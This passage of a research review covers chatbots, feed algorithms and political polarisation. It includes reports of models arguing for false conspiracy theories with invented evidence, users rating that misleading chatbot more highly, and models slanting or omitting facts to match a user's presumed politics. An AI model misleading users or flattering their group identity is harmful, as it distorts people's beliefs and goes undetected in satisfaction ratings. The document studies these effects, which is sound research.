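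People rated how warmly they felt toward each party, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. The researchers measured affective polarisation as warmth toward a person's own party minus warmth toward the other one. This difference averaged 47.5 points at the start. People also estimated how far apart the two parties were on their chosen issue.

The chatbot that supported the other party but shared the person's opinion had the largest effect. Compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion, people who talked to it had a 5.3-point smaller gap in warmth toward the two parties, mostly because they felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party. They also saw the two parties as 9.6 points closer on the issue.

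With an ally who disagreed, the gap in warmth was 3.1 points smaller and the perceived division 4.6 points smaller. This was mainly because people felt 2.3 points cooler toward their own party and placed it 5.4 points further from their own position. That counts as less polarisation on this measure, even though it doesn't mean people felt warmer toward their opponents.

An opponent who disagreed as expected also seemed to reduce the gap in warmth by 3.0 points, but that effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

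An unexpected stance changed how people saw the parties, but none of the conversations made people's own positions on tariffs or abortion detectably more or less extreme. When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, the only remaining difference was that people who had talked with a dissenting ally still placed their own party 3.9 points further away.

All of these effects are measured against talking with an ally who agrees, because every group had a political conversation. If talking with the ally made people more partisan, part of the apparent improvement comes only from avoiding that harm. Kim and colleagues chose this comparison because most political talk is between people who already agree.

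In the simple model, the agreeing opponent has an agreement weight of 1 on the issue itself. Full agreement can therefore go along with less hostility if it comes from the other side. But it can also mislead people about the other side. The chatbot told Democrats that a Republican agreed with them and Republicans that a Democrat agreed with them, whatever their position was, so its stance contained no information about what real members of the other party think. Kim and colleagues suggest that such chats may correct exaggerated ideas of how extreme opponents are, which is plausible because people often overestimate this. A chatbot could correct the same mistake by reporting actual polling, without making up an opponent who agrees.

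People also liked the disagreeing chatbots less. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.80 points lower with the dissenting ally and 0.71 lower with the disagreeing opponent, but only 0.28 lower with the agreeing opponent. People seem to have minded disagreement more than hearing from the other party.

### Correcting people without meeting them halfway

Disagreement can still persuade people when it comes with evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and people rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated.

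In the original results, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound.

The researchers have since corrected those figures because they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The journal *Science* alerted readers in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* while it evaluated the corrected results. The corrected dataset that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The reduction in belief is still about 20 percent and lasts two months.

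This is hard to reconcile with a strict tolerance limit, under which someone who is 90 percent sure that the 2020 US election was stolen should ignore a chatbot that flatly denies it. In the original analysis, the effect was smaller for people who considered the theory more important to their worldview, but even those who rated it most important moved by 5.8 points. People may have something like a tolerance limit, but it seems to depend on how much a belief matters to them, and it isn't absolute.

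The chatbot adapted its reasons to each person, but not its conclusion. The agreement weight measures only how far the conclusion moves. Suppose Ben says the lower speed limit can't have helped, because injuries also fell in towns that kept the old one. A chatbot could give him a personalised and fully truthful answer by saying that injuries fell 4 percent in those towns and 10 percent in his, and still arrive at 6 percent.

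Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested another kind of tailoring on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One chatbot tailored its information to the person's claim, and another tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than a simple statement that it was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. People who were most convinced at the start changed the most, contrary to what a tolerance limit would predict, although their confidence also had the most room to fall.

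*Just the facts* (2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the debunking effect also held up in most of them. This suggests that a chatbot can get people to listen without conceding part of a false belief, as long as it can answer their reasons for holding it. But the participants were paid and had agreed to take part, so the experiments can't show how many people would choose to start such a conversation or stay in it.

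### The same persuasion in favour of falsehoods

If people will listen to an AI that contradicts them, they might also listen to one that misleads them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The researchers fact-checked the theories and judged 91 percent false and 2 percent true.

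The table gives the average change in belief in points. Except in the third row, the chatbots had permission to make up evidence.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
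| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the difference in average size between shifts toward and away from belief in a theory was too small to distinguish from chance. With the first chatbot, though, large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16 percent moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

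People also gave the misleading chatbot better ratings. In the first experiment, they scored its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They found it more collaborative and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversation and by 0.37 after the other one. They rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. A company relying on these ratings could not have told that one chatbot was misleading its users.

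Afterwards, everyone who had heard the case *for* a theory learned that the AI might have lied, then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below.

So the correction more than undid the damage, but being misled first may still have weakened its effect. People who heard only the case against a theory ended up 12 or 13 points below their starting belief, a drop two to four times as large as that of people who were misled and then corrected. The comparison is rough, because the two groups had different conversations and the first experiment used a different model for the correction. The correction also came within minutes, together with an admission that the AI had probably lied, while someone who gets a false answer at home may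 never hear either.

#### Truthful claims and truthful conclusions

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left its ability to debunk them almost unchanged. Part of the reason for the drop in promotion is that in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations reduced belief by 14.4 points.

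GPT-5.2 did this without being told to be accurate. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average.

But even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o increased belief by 4.6 points, although only about 6 percent of its checkable supporting claims were clearly false. It could still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, as Ana's and Ben's chatbots did with the injury figures. A rule against false statements therefore removes much of the harm, but a truthful report also needs a conclusion that the evidence supports.

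The fourth experiment found a clearer advantage for the truth in what people were willing to post. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for a theory, the proportion rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If that holds outside an experiment, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less readily than corrections.

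People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions. These results suggest that real people's receptiveness to AI, as in the simple model's formula, does not depend on whether its claims are true, which is a problem with treating openness as a goal in itself. If partial agreement did make people listen, its value would depend on whether what they heard next was true.

### Replies to allies and opponents on Reddit

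Those experiments measured private beliefs and imaginary posts. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments that 334,002 people wrote on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, before and after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. To account for seasonal patterns, they compared the change that winter with the change at the same time a year earlier.

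The researchers scored the political slant of each forum comment by its vocabulary, using phrases that Democrats or Republicans had favoured in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants". After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. They say this is enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. Over the same period, comments became slightly less hostile and less toxic.

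Wang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the chatbot is sycophantic toward the post being answered. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot to help her reply to a neighbour who loves the new speed limit. The draft picks up the neighbour's enthusiasm, and Ana posts something stronger than she would have written alone. If she asks for help replying to Ben, the draft concedes some of his points, and she comes across as more moderate than usual. The study found both patterns, but the first was stronger, so polarisation increased overall. Hostility, however, fell by similar amounts in replies to allies and opponents.

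The evidence for this depends on knowing which comments people wrote with AI, which Wang and colleagues had to guess from four features of the text: its length, its use of the passive voice, how predictable it was to a language model, and a detector's estimate of the chance that a human wrote it. In the analysis of replies, they counted a comment as AI-assisted if it was among the 30 percent that the detector rated least likely to be written by a human.

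That cutoff can't give a share of AI-assisted comments close to the true one. About three quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT existed, yet the detector gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent chance of being human. Many of the "AI-assisted" comments must have been written by people. The researchers argue that random errors average out over millions of comments, but these errors may not be random, since the comments in the AI-assisted group were also longer and more predictable. Some of the difference between "AI" and "human" replies could therefore come from comparing long, fluent comments with short ones.

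The overall shift in slant doesn't depend on the cutoff. The shift was concentrated among less active users, whose writing also moved the most towards AI text. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out three weeks, six months or a year earlier, they found no similar rise in polarisation.

The fall in hostility is harder to attribute to AI. It was larger among the most active users, whose writing showed few signs of AI, and it appeared even in comments classified as human-written. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms. But people may also have calmed down after the midterm elections on November 8.

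The data cover only the first three months of ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues note that the data show what people posted, not what they believed. Someone who posts a more liberal comment because a chatbot drafted it may not have become more liberal.

### What a chatbot infers from a label

A chatbot can also adjust to a user who hasn't given an opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models 450 invented news events, each with evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning view. The models commented on each event, sometimes with a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion about the event, or both. A panel of three language models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, then scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

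All 13 models leaned toward the view they associated with the user's group, even when the user hadn't expressed a view. Most also leaned toward a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to one signal tended to respond least to the other. Kimi-K2.5's most rightward and most leftward shifts were 15.8 points apart when it was given only the user's group, but when it was given only an opinion, it moved slightly away from that opinion. For Llama-3.3-70B, the difference was 4.6 points for group and 10.3 for opinion. A test that used only stated opinions would have made Kimi-K2.5 look resistant to sycophancy.

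When a user described as a committed conservative gave a left-leaning opinion, answers from Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved nearly 7 points to the right, following the label rather than the opinion. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, chatbots that broke the link between party and opinion made people see the parties as closer together. Models that treat users as following their party's line could strengthen that link, although Fu and colleagues measured only the models' answers, not their effect on readers.

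Much of the slant came from omission. The language models used as judges found that 9 percent of answers left out one side's facts when the prompt included no information about the user. This rose to 20 percent with a group label, 28 percent with an opinion and 39 percent with both. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because they described the task as preparing an analysis for a user with this background, which could sound like a request to tailor the answer. The scores are also imprecise, with a correlation of 0.63 between the judges' scores and human ratings on a sample of 100 answers.

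### Balance between viewpoints

A chatbot can give everyone both sides instead of guessing what each user wants. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built Infobot, a chatbot that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and four argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax. Users clicked on headlines to read short summaries.

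Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, reports that in a first study of 177 Americans, people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than people without them and were keener to use it again. A second study, of 58 people grouped by their beliefs about climate change, had the same result. Both groups in the first study opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but those with strong conspiracy beliefs spent significantly less time on the mainstream ones.

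This is some evidence that people who distrust the mainstream media will use a source that includes it. It doesn't show that they trusted the chatbot because it was balanced, since nobody tried a one-sided version. People could also trust the chatbot and intend to use it without forming more accurate beliefs, particularly if they skim the articles they disagree with.

Dubey herself warned that giving fringe views equal space can create a false equivalence. A chatbot that aims for the midpoint between people's claims, instead of following the evidence, rewards whoever makes the most extreme claim. The midpoint between Ana's 20 percent and Ben's zero is 10 percent, but the best estimate from the injury figures is 6 percent. If Ana had claimed 40 percent, the midpoint would have risen to 20 percent with no new evidence.

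Balance also differs from partial agreement. A chatbot that half-agreed with its users would give climate sceptics and climate campaigners different mixes of articles. Infobot gave everyone the same mix, which moved the selection toward the sceptics' beliefs but away from both the campaigners' beliefs and the scientific evidence. Presenting both sides may be the fairest thing a chatbot can do on a question of value, such as whether safety should outweigh delivery times, but on a question of fact it can describe the disagreement and still say which side the evidence supports.

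### Degrees of agreement

None of these experiments tested a chatbot at three or more levels of agreement with people on the same topic. The partisan chatbots either agreed or disagreed, the conspiracy chatbots argued for or against a theory, and Infobot had only one mix of articles.

Two experiments described earlier came closer. But the gun control chats used ordinary GPT-4o without setting it to a known level of agreement, and the policy discussions with four personas in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* couldn't show whether a middle level of agreement made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

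The middle setting therefore remains untested in political conversation. Researchers could test it directly by asking people with opposing views the same factual question, such as how much a policy reduced crime, and randomly assigning them to chatbots that state the evidence plainly, move partway toward the user's answer or agree completely. The chatbots would need to use the same tone, and the researchers would need to measure people's beliefs again weeks later.

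## Social media feeds changed by experiment

Researchers have also changed which posts people see in real social media feeds, but a single change can alter several features of those posts at once. Suppose Ben sees a post from another driver saying that the speed limit achieved nothing. The post *agrees* with him, and if it also calls the campaigners liars, it is *hostile* too. A campaigner's post calling drivers selfish is hostile but disagrees with him. A feed that ranks posts by predicted *engagement*, such as clicks, likes and replies, might put that post first because he is likely to reply. A feed with a *political slant* shows everyone more posts from one side, which would match the views of either Ana or Ben but not both.

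### Fewer posts from like-minded people

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics ran a set of experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and published the first results in July 2023. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the worry about filter bubbles most directly, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4 percent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. But only about 7 percent of what the median user saw was about politics.

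The experiment had 23,377 participants and ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. For about half of them, the researchers moved everything from like-minded sources down the feed, which changed what they saw as follows:

| Share of what people saw | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
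| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From repeat posters of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. People also counteracted the change to their feeds a little by becoming more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

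"Like-minded" here describes the source of a post, not its content. Showing Ben fewer holiday photos from a friend who votes as he does would count as reducing like-minded content, even though the photos don't confirm any of his beliefs. Nyhan and colleagues didn't measure the slant of the posts, so they may have removed fewer one-sided arguments than the table suggests. For ethical reasons, they also chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it. They note that adding more could polarise people even if removing some doesn't make them less polarised.

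### Emergency changes during the experiment

A second experiment removed engagement ranking instead. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some people a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. According to the journalist Mathew Ingram, the study used data from more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. After three months, their political knowledge, issue polarisation and affective polarisation hadn't changed significantly.

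Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the ordinary feed in this comparison differed from Facebook's usual one. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit misinformation about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues didn't report them. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent after the election.

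Guess and colleagues found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop and had applied throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown only about 22 percent less than the chronological feed. The correction is probably smaller, because the election came almost halfway through the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

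The dispute is mainly about what people saw. It makes the null result harder to apply to other periods, but it doesn't show that people's attitudes would have changed with the usual algorithm. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues ran on the same dates and has the same problem. The public still doesn't know exactly when Meta made most of the changes or what each one did. Later researchers worked without a platform's cooperation by building their own platform, using browser extensions or paying people to change their settings.

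### More slanted video recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, made recommendations *more* agreeable. They built a copy of YouTube with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage. People watched a first video and then chose each of the next ones from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side.

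Three experiments used this design, with 1,650, 1,679 and 2,715 people in the final analyses. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives.

Attitudes barely changed, with two exceptions in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments could reliably detect differences as small as 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected any large shift.

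For moderates, the first video sometimes mattered more than the recommendations. Those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one when the recommendations were slanted, but not detectably so when they were balanced. Balanced recommendations may therefore offset a one-sided start, but the effects are so small that this needs a direct test.

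A fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations radicalise people by becoming steadily more extreme. People watched fixed sequences of videos that either stayed at the same level or grew more extreme, and the increase had no detectable effect. In the real recommendations the researchers collected, the videos recommended after extreme ones were on average slightly more moderate.

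These experiments compared feeds in which half or three quarters of the options agreed with the last video, so they don't show what would happen if every option agreed. They also used YouTube's recommendations for each video without personalising them to anyone's viewing history. Personalised recommendations might have been more persuasive.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Experiments that changed how much hostility people saw in their feeds have had more effect on how they feel about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2024 with Democrats and Republicans who used X, formerly Twitter. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the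 other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile and made up about 11 percent of what people saw.

The 1,256 people who finished the study used X for ten days. The extension did not change their feeds for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds, so they saw 91.2 percent fewer of them than a control group did. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts, and people saw 23.1 percent more of them than their control group did.

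Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees cooler. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice as large. When Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people within the feed, those who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported more of both. These differences weren't significant in the survey after the experiment. Neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted posts.

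The experiment that added posts chose ones that fitted the person's own politics, so it increased agreement and hostility together. The experiment that moved hostile posts down the feed gives cleaner evidence about hostility, because it did so whichever side the posts came from. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content by a third, while uncivil content fell only slightly, and found no change in affective polarisation. The contrast suggests that hostile posts affect how people feel about opponents more than like-minded posts do, though the two teams studied different platforms in different elections.

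A much longer experiment supports this. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for 9,386 people, between September 2024 and February 2025. They compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives:

- moving up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
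- doing the same while moving down insults and moral outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that broke stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected people in both parties to value
- adding news from 95 credible sources with varied politics

Averaged over all five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Only the second and fifth alternatives had a statistically significant effect individually. Breaking stereotypes, which had reduced hostility when a chatbot did it, didn't have a significant effect here.

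That reduction is tiny, but Nyhan and colleagues calculated that their sample could detect an effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations. They would probably have detected an effect if cutting like-minded sources had reduced polarisation as much as these rankings did.

Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge, however, so a feed can make people slightly less hostile without making their beliefs more accurate. Their participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

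The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the last survey drew just 3,739 responses, although the researchers found no sign that people who dropped out differed from those who stayed. The study used different rankings and a different measure from the one by Piccardi and colleagues, but it found an effect in the same direction after months instead of days.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

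The Meta experiment with chronological feeds switched an algorithm off for people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested switching one on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

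Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's engagement and moved their political views to the right. On an index of all the questions about policies and current events, those who switched ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views. Neither change significantly affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

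So an algorithm can change opinions without changing how people feel about the other party. The University of St.Gallen, one researcher's university, suggests in *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* that opinions on current issues may be easier to shift than political identities.

#### A slant that isn't agreement

The researchers collected posts from both kinds of feed and found that the algorithm favoured conservative content. Among Democrats, 9.3 percent of the political posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative, compared with 5.4 percent in the chronological feed. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 54.2 and 52.4 percent. On this measure, the algorithmic feed agreed less with Democrats' views and slightly more with those of Republicans and independents. However, the algorithm showed each group more posts by political activists from its own side.

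The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to establish this difference. If the difference is real, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties' opinions even though it didn't make people like each other less.

Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly six times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, after adjusting for differences between users, but that doesn't mean each reader agreed with them. People can reply to a post because it annoys them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, describe engagement as at best an indirect guide to the values people say they hold.

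#### Why switching it off did nothing

People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched than for people who hadn't. Turning the algorithm off doesn't unfollow anyone, so someone who has used it for years may keep seeing much of the content it led them to.

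This could also explain why Guess and colleagues saw no change in attitudes, because most of their participants had presumably used Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm for a long time.

The asymmetry on X might also reflect differences between the people who used each feed before the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues randomised which feed people used during the experiment, but not which one they had used before it. Someone who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed might react differently to an algorithm from someone who had kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but personality could still play a part.

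### What a few weeks can show

The null results are strong evidence against fast, large effects on typical users. If a filter bubble could radicalise most people within an evening, Liu and colleagues should have seen larger shifts. Removing a third of like-minded posts for three months should also have reduced Americans' hostility if those posts were sustaining it from week to week.

Slow effects are harder to exclude. Suppose a feed pushes people apart by 0.03 standard deviations every three months. Nyhan and colleagues can't rule out an effect that small on most of their measures. If it accumulated without fading, it would reach 0.6 standard deviations in five years. Many effects of persuasion do fade, so this isn't a forecast, but we can't learn from a three-month experiment whether a feed's effects fade or accumulate.

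Experiments on individuals can also miss effects that spread through a network, however long they last. To see why, suppose a person's hostility is

Y = a + τT + σp

where a is their hostility if no feeds change. T is 1 if the researchers change that person's feed and 0 if they don't, and p is the share of all users whose feeds change. τ is the effect of a person's own feed, and σ is the effect of everyone else's. People in the treatment and control groups use the same network, so p is the same for both. Subtracting one group's average from the other's leaves only τ, but a platform that changed every feed would produce τ + σ.

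In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, p was about 0.005 percent of Facebook's monthly US users. Nobody would write differently because of a change that small. If Facebook stopped rewarding angry posts for everyone, people might write fewer of them, and even users whose own ranking mattered little would see a calmer feed. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that engagement ranking polarises societies through this kind of feedback, in which algorithms promote hostility toward opponents and users learn to express more of it. The paper bases this argument on theory and earlier studies and does not measure σ. Stray and colleagues also expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if platforms adopted them, but σ could be positive or negative.

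Researchers could measure it by changing the feeds of whole communities, such as all the users in some towns but not in others. That would need the platform's help and far more users than a browser extension can reach.

### From feeds to chatbots

A feed has to infer Ben's views from his clicks, and it can only show him posts that somebody has written. A chatbot can read his claim that the speed limit made no difference and answer it directly. It can also include only the facts that suit him, even if nobody has ever posted that combination.

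Politics also made up only a small part of most people's Facebook feeds, whereas a chatbot conversation about the speed limit is entirely about that policy. So the null result for like-minded sources on Facebook doesn't show that belief-confirming chatbots are harmless. Chatbots have changed people's confidence in conspiracy theories by more than 10 points out of 100 in a few minutes, far more than any of these feeds changed opinions.

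The results on hostility don't transfer directly to chatbots either. Piccardi and colleagues reduced people's exposure to other users' anger. A chatbot can agree with Ben about the speed limit without insulting Ana, and it can disagree with him politely. Making a chatbot less agreeable is therefore a different change from making a feed less hostile, and could affect people differently.

The lesson from switching off X's algorithm may also apply to chatbots that remember earlier conversations. If a company made such a chatbot more truthful, its old notes on a user's beliefs might keep shaping its answers, much as the accounts people followed kept shaping their feeds. An experiment on long-time users could then find little change even if the original design had affected them. Researchers could check for this by including new users, or by clearing the chatbot's memory for a random half of the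 participants.

Chatbots and feeds also differ in how often they reach people. Kim and colleagues reduced hostility with one chatbot conversation, but the reduction had disappeared when they followed up weeks later. Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect, but they measured it while people were still using the altered feeds. A platform can maintain a small effect by changing what people see every day, while a chatbot would have to keep having political conversations with the same people.

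## AI models trained by politically different audiences

In the experiments above, researchers decided which chatbot or feed most people got. Outside experiments, people choose for themselves, and a company may train the next version of its chatbot on its users' feedback. Suppose campaigners like Ana mostly use one chatbot and drivers like Ben mostly use another. If each company trains its chatbot on its own users' ratings, the two chatbots may start to give different answers about the speed limit. New campaigners and drivers then have a reason to pick the chatbot their own group already uses.

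In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) call this loop the "centrifugal alignment spiral". It works only if people with different politics choose different models, their feedback pushes those models apart, and the resulting differences affect what people choose next. Feedback can have this effect because the models learn from different people, whereas the single AI in the lock-in model described earlier learned from everybody and drew its users toward one answer.

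### Who uses which model

Some of the same researchers had earlier asked 1,884 Americans to judge answers from four AI systems and then choose one to use, with a reward for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later paid task. People also returned to a model they had previously preferred 71 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Törnberg and colleagues' calculations imply that people shown brand names returned about 77 percent of the time and people shown neutral labels about 65 percent, so brand loyalty doesn't fully explain the habit.

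It's less clear that people were choosing models for their political content. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans who compared the major models available by late summer 2025 rated Grok's answers to contentious questions the most left-wing. Republicans who chose Grok may have done so because of its reputation or its owner, Elon Musk. If so, retraining a model on its users' opinions might do little to change who uses it.

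Newer versions of Grok fit its reputation better. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in one comparison. Сизов (2026) writes in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that when the research studio Convovo made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 midterm races, Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92 percent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time. The companies' consumer apps declined to answer. Neither test shows that user feedback caused the difference, since a company can also slant its model on purpose.

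People sort themselves by politics more sharply when they can see a chatbot's slant. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let people choose between a fact-checking chatbot that searched left-leaning news sites and one that searched right-leaning sites. Among liberals, 88.8 percent picked the left-leaning chatbot, and among conservatives, 64.2 percent picked the right-leaning one.

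The actual market is much less divided. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats used chatbots in a February 2026 survey. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports that 44 percent of adults use ChatGPT, 8 percent use Grok and 6 percent use Claude. Even if everyone who used a chatbot but not ChatGPT belonged to the same party, roughly three quarters of that party's chatbot users would still use ChatGPT.

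### Opposite audiences for identical copies

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback can make models diverge by training two copies of the same model on different audiences. One audience was 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other was the reverse. The users were simulated, with preferences taken from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions with each party's answers.

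For each of 500 political questions, the original model generated eight responses, each choosing one of the survey's answer options. Simulated Democrats preferred the response whose option was most popular among real Democrats and rejected the response whose option was least popular. Simulated Republicans did the same with Republican opinion. The researchers collected 50 such preferences per question for each copy, then applied direct preference optimisation, which raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

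Finally, they gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. They repeated the whole process five times for each of three models:

| Model | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |

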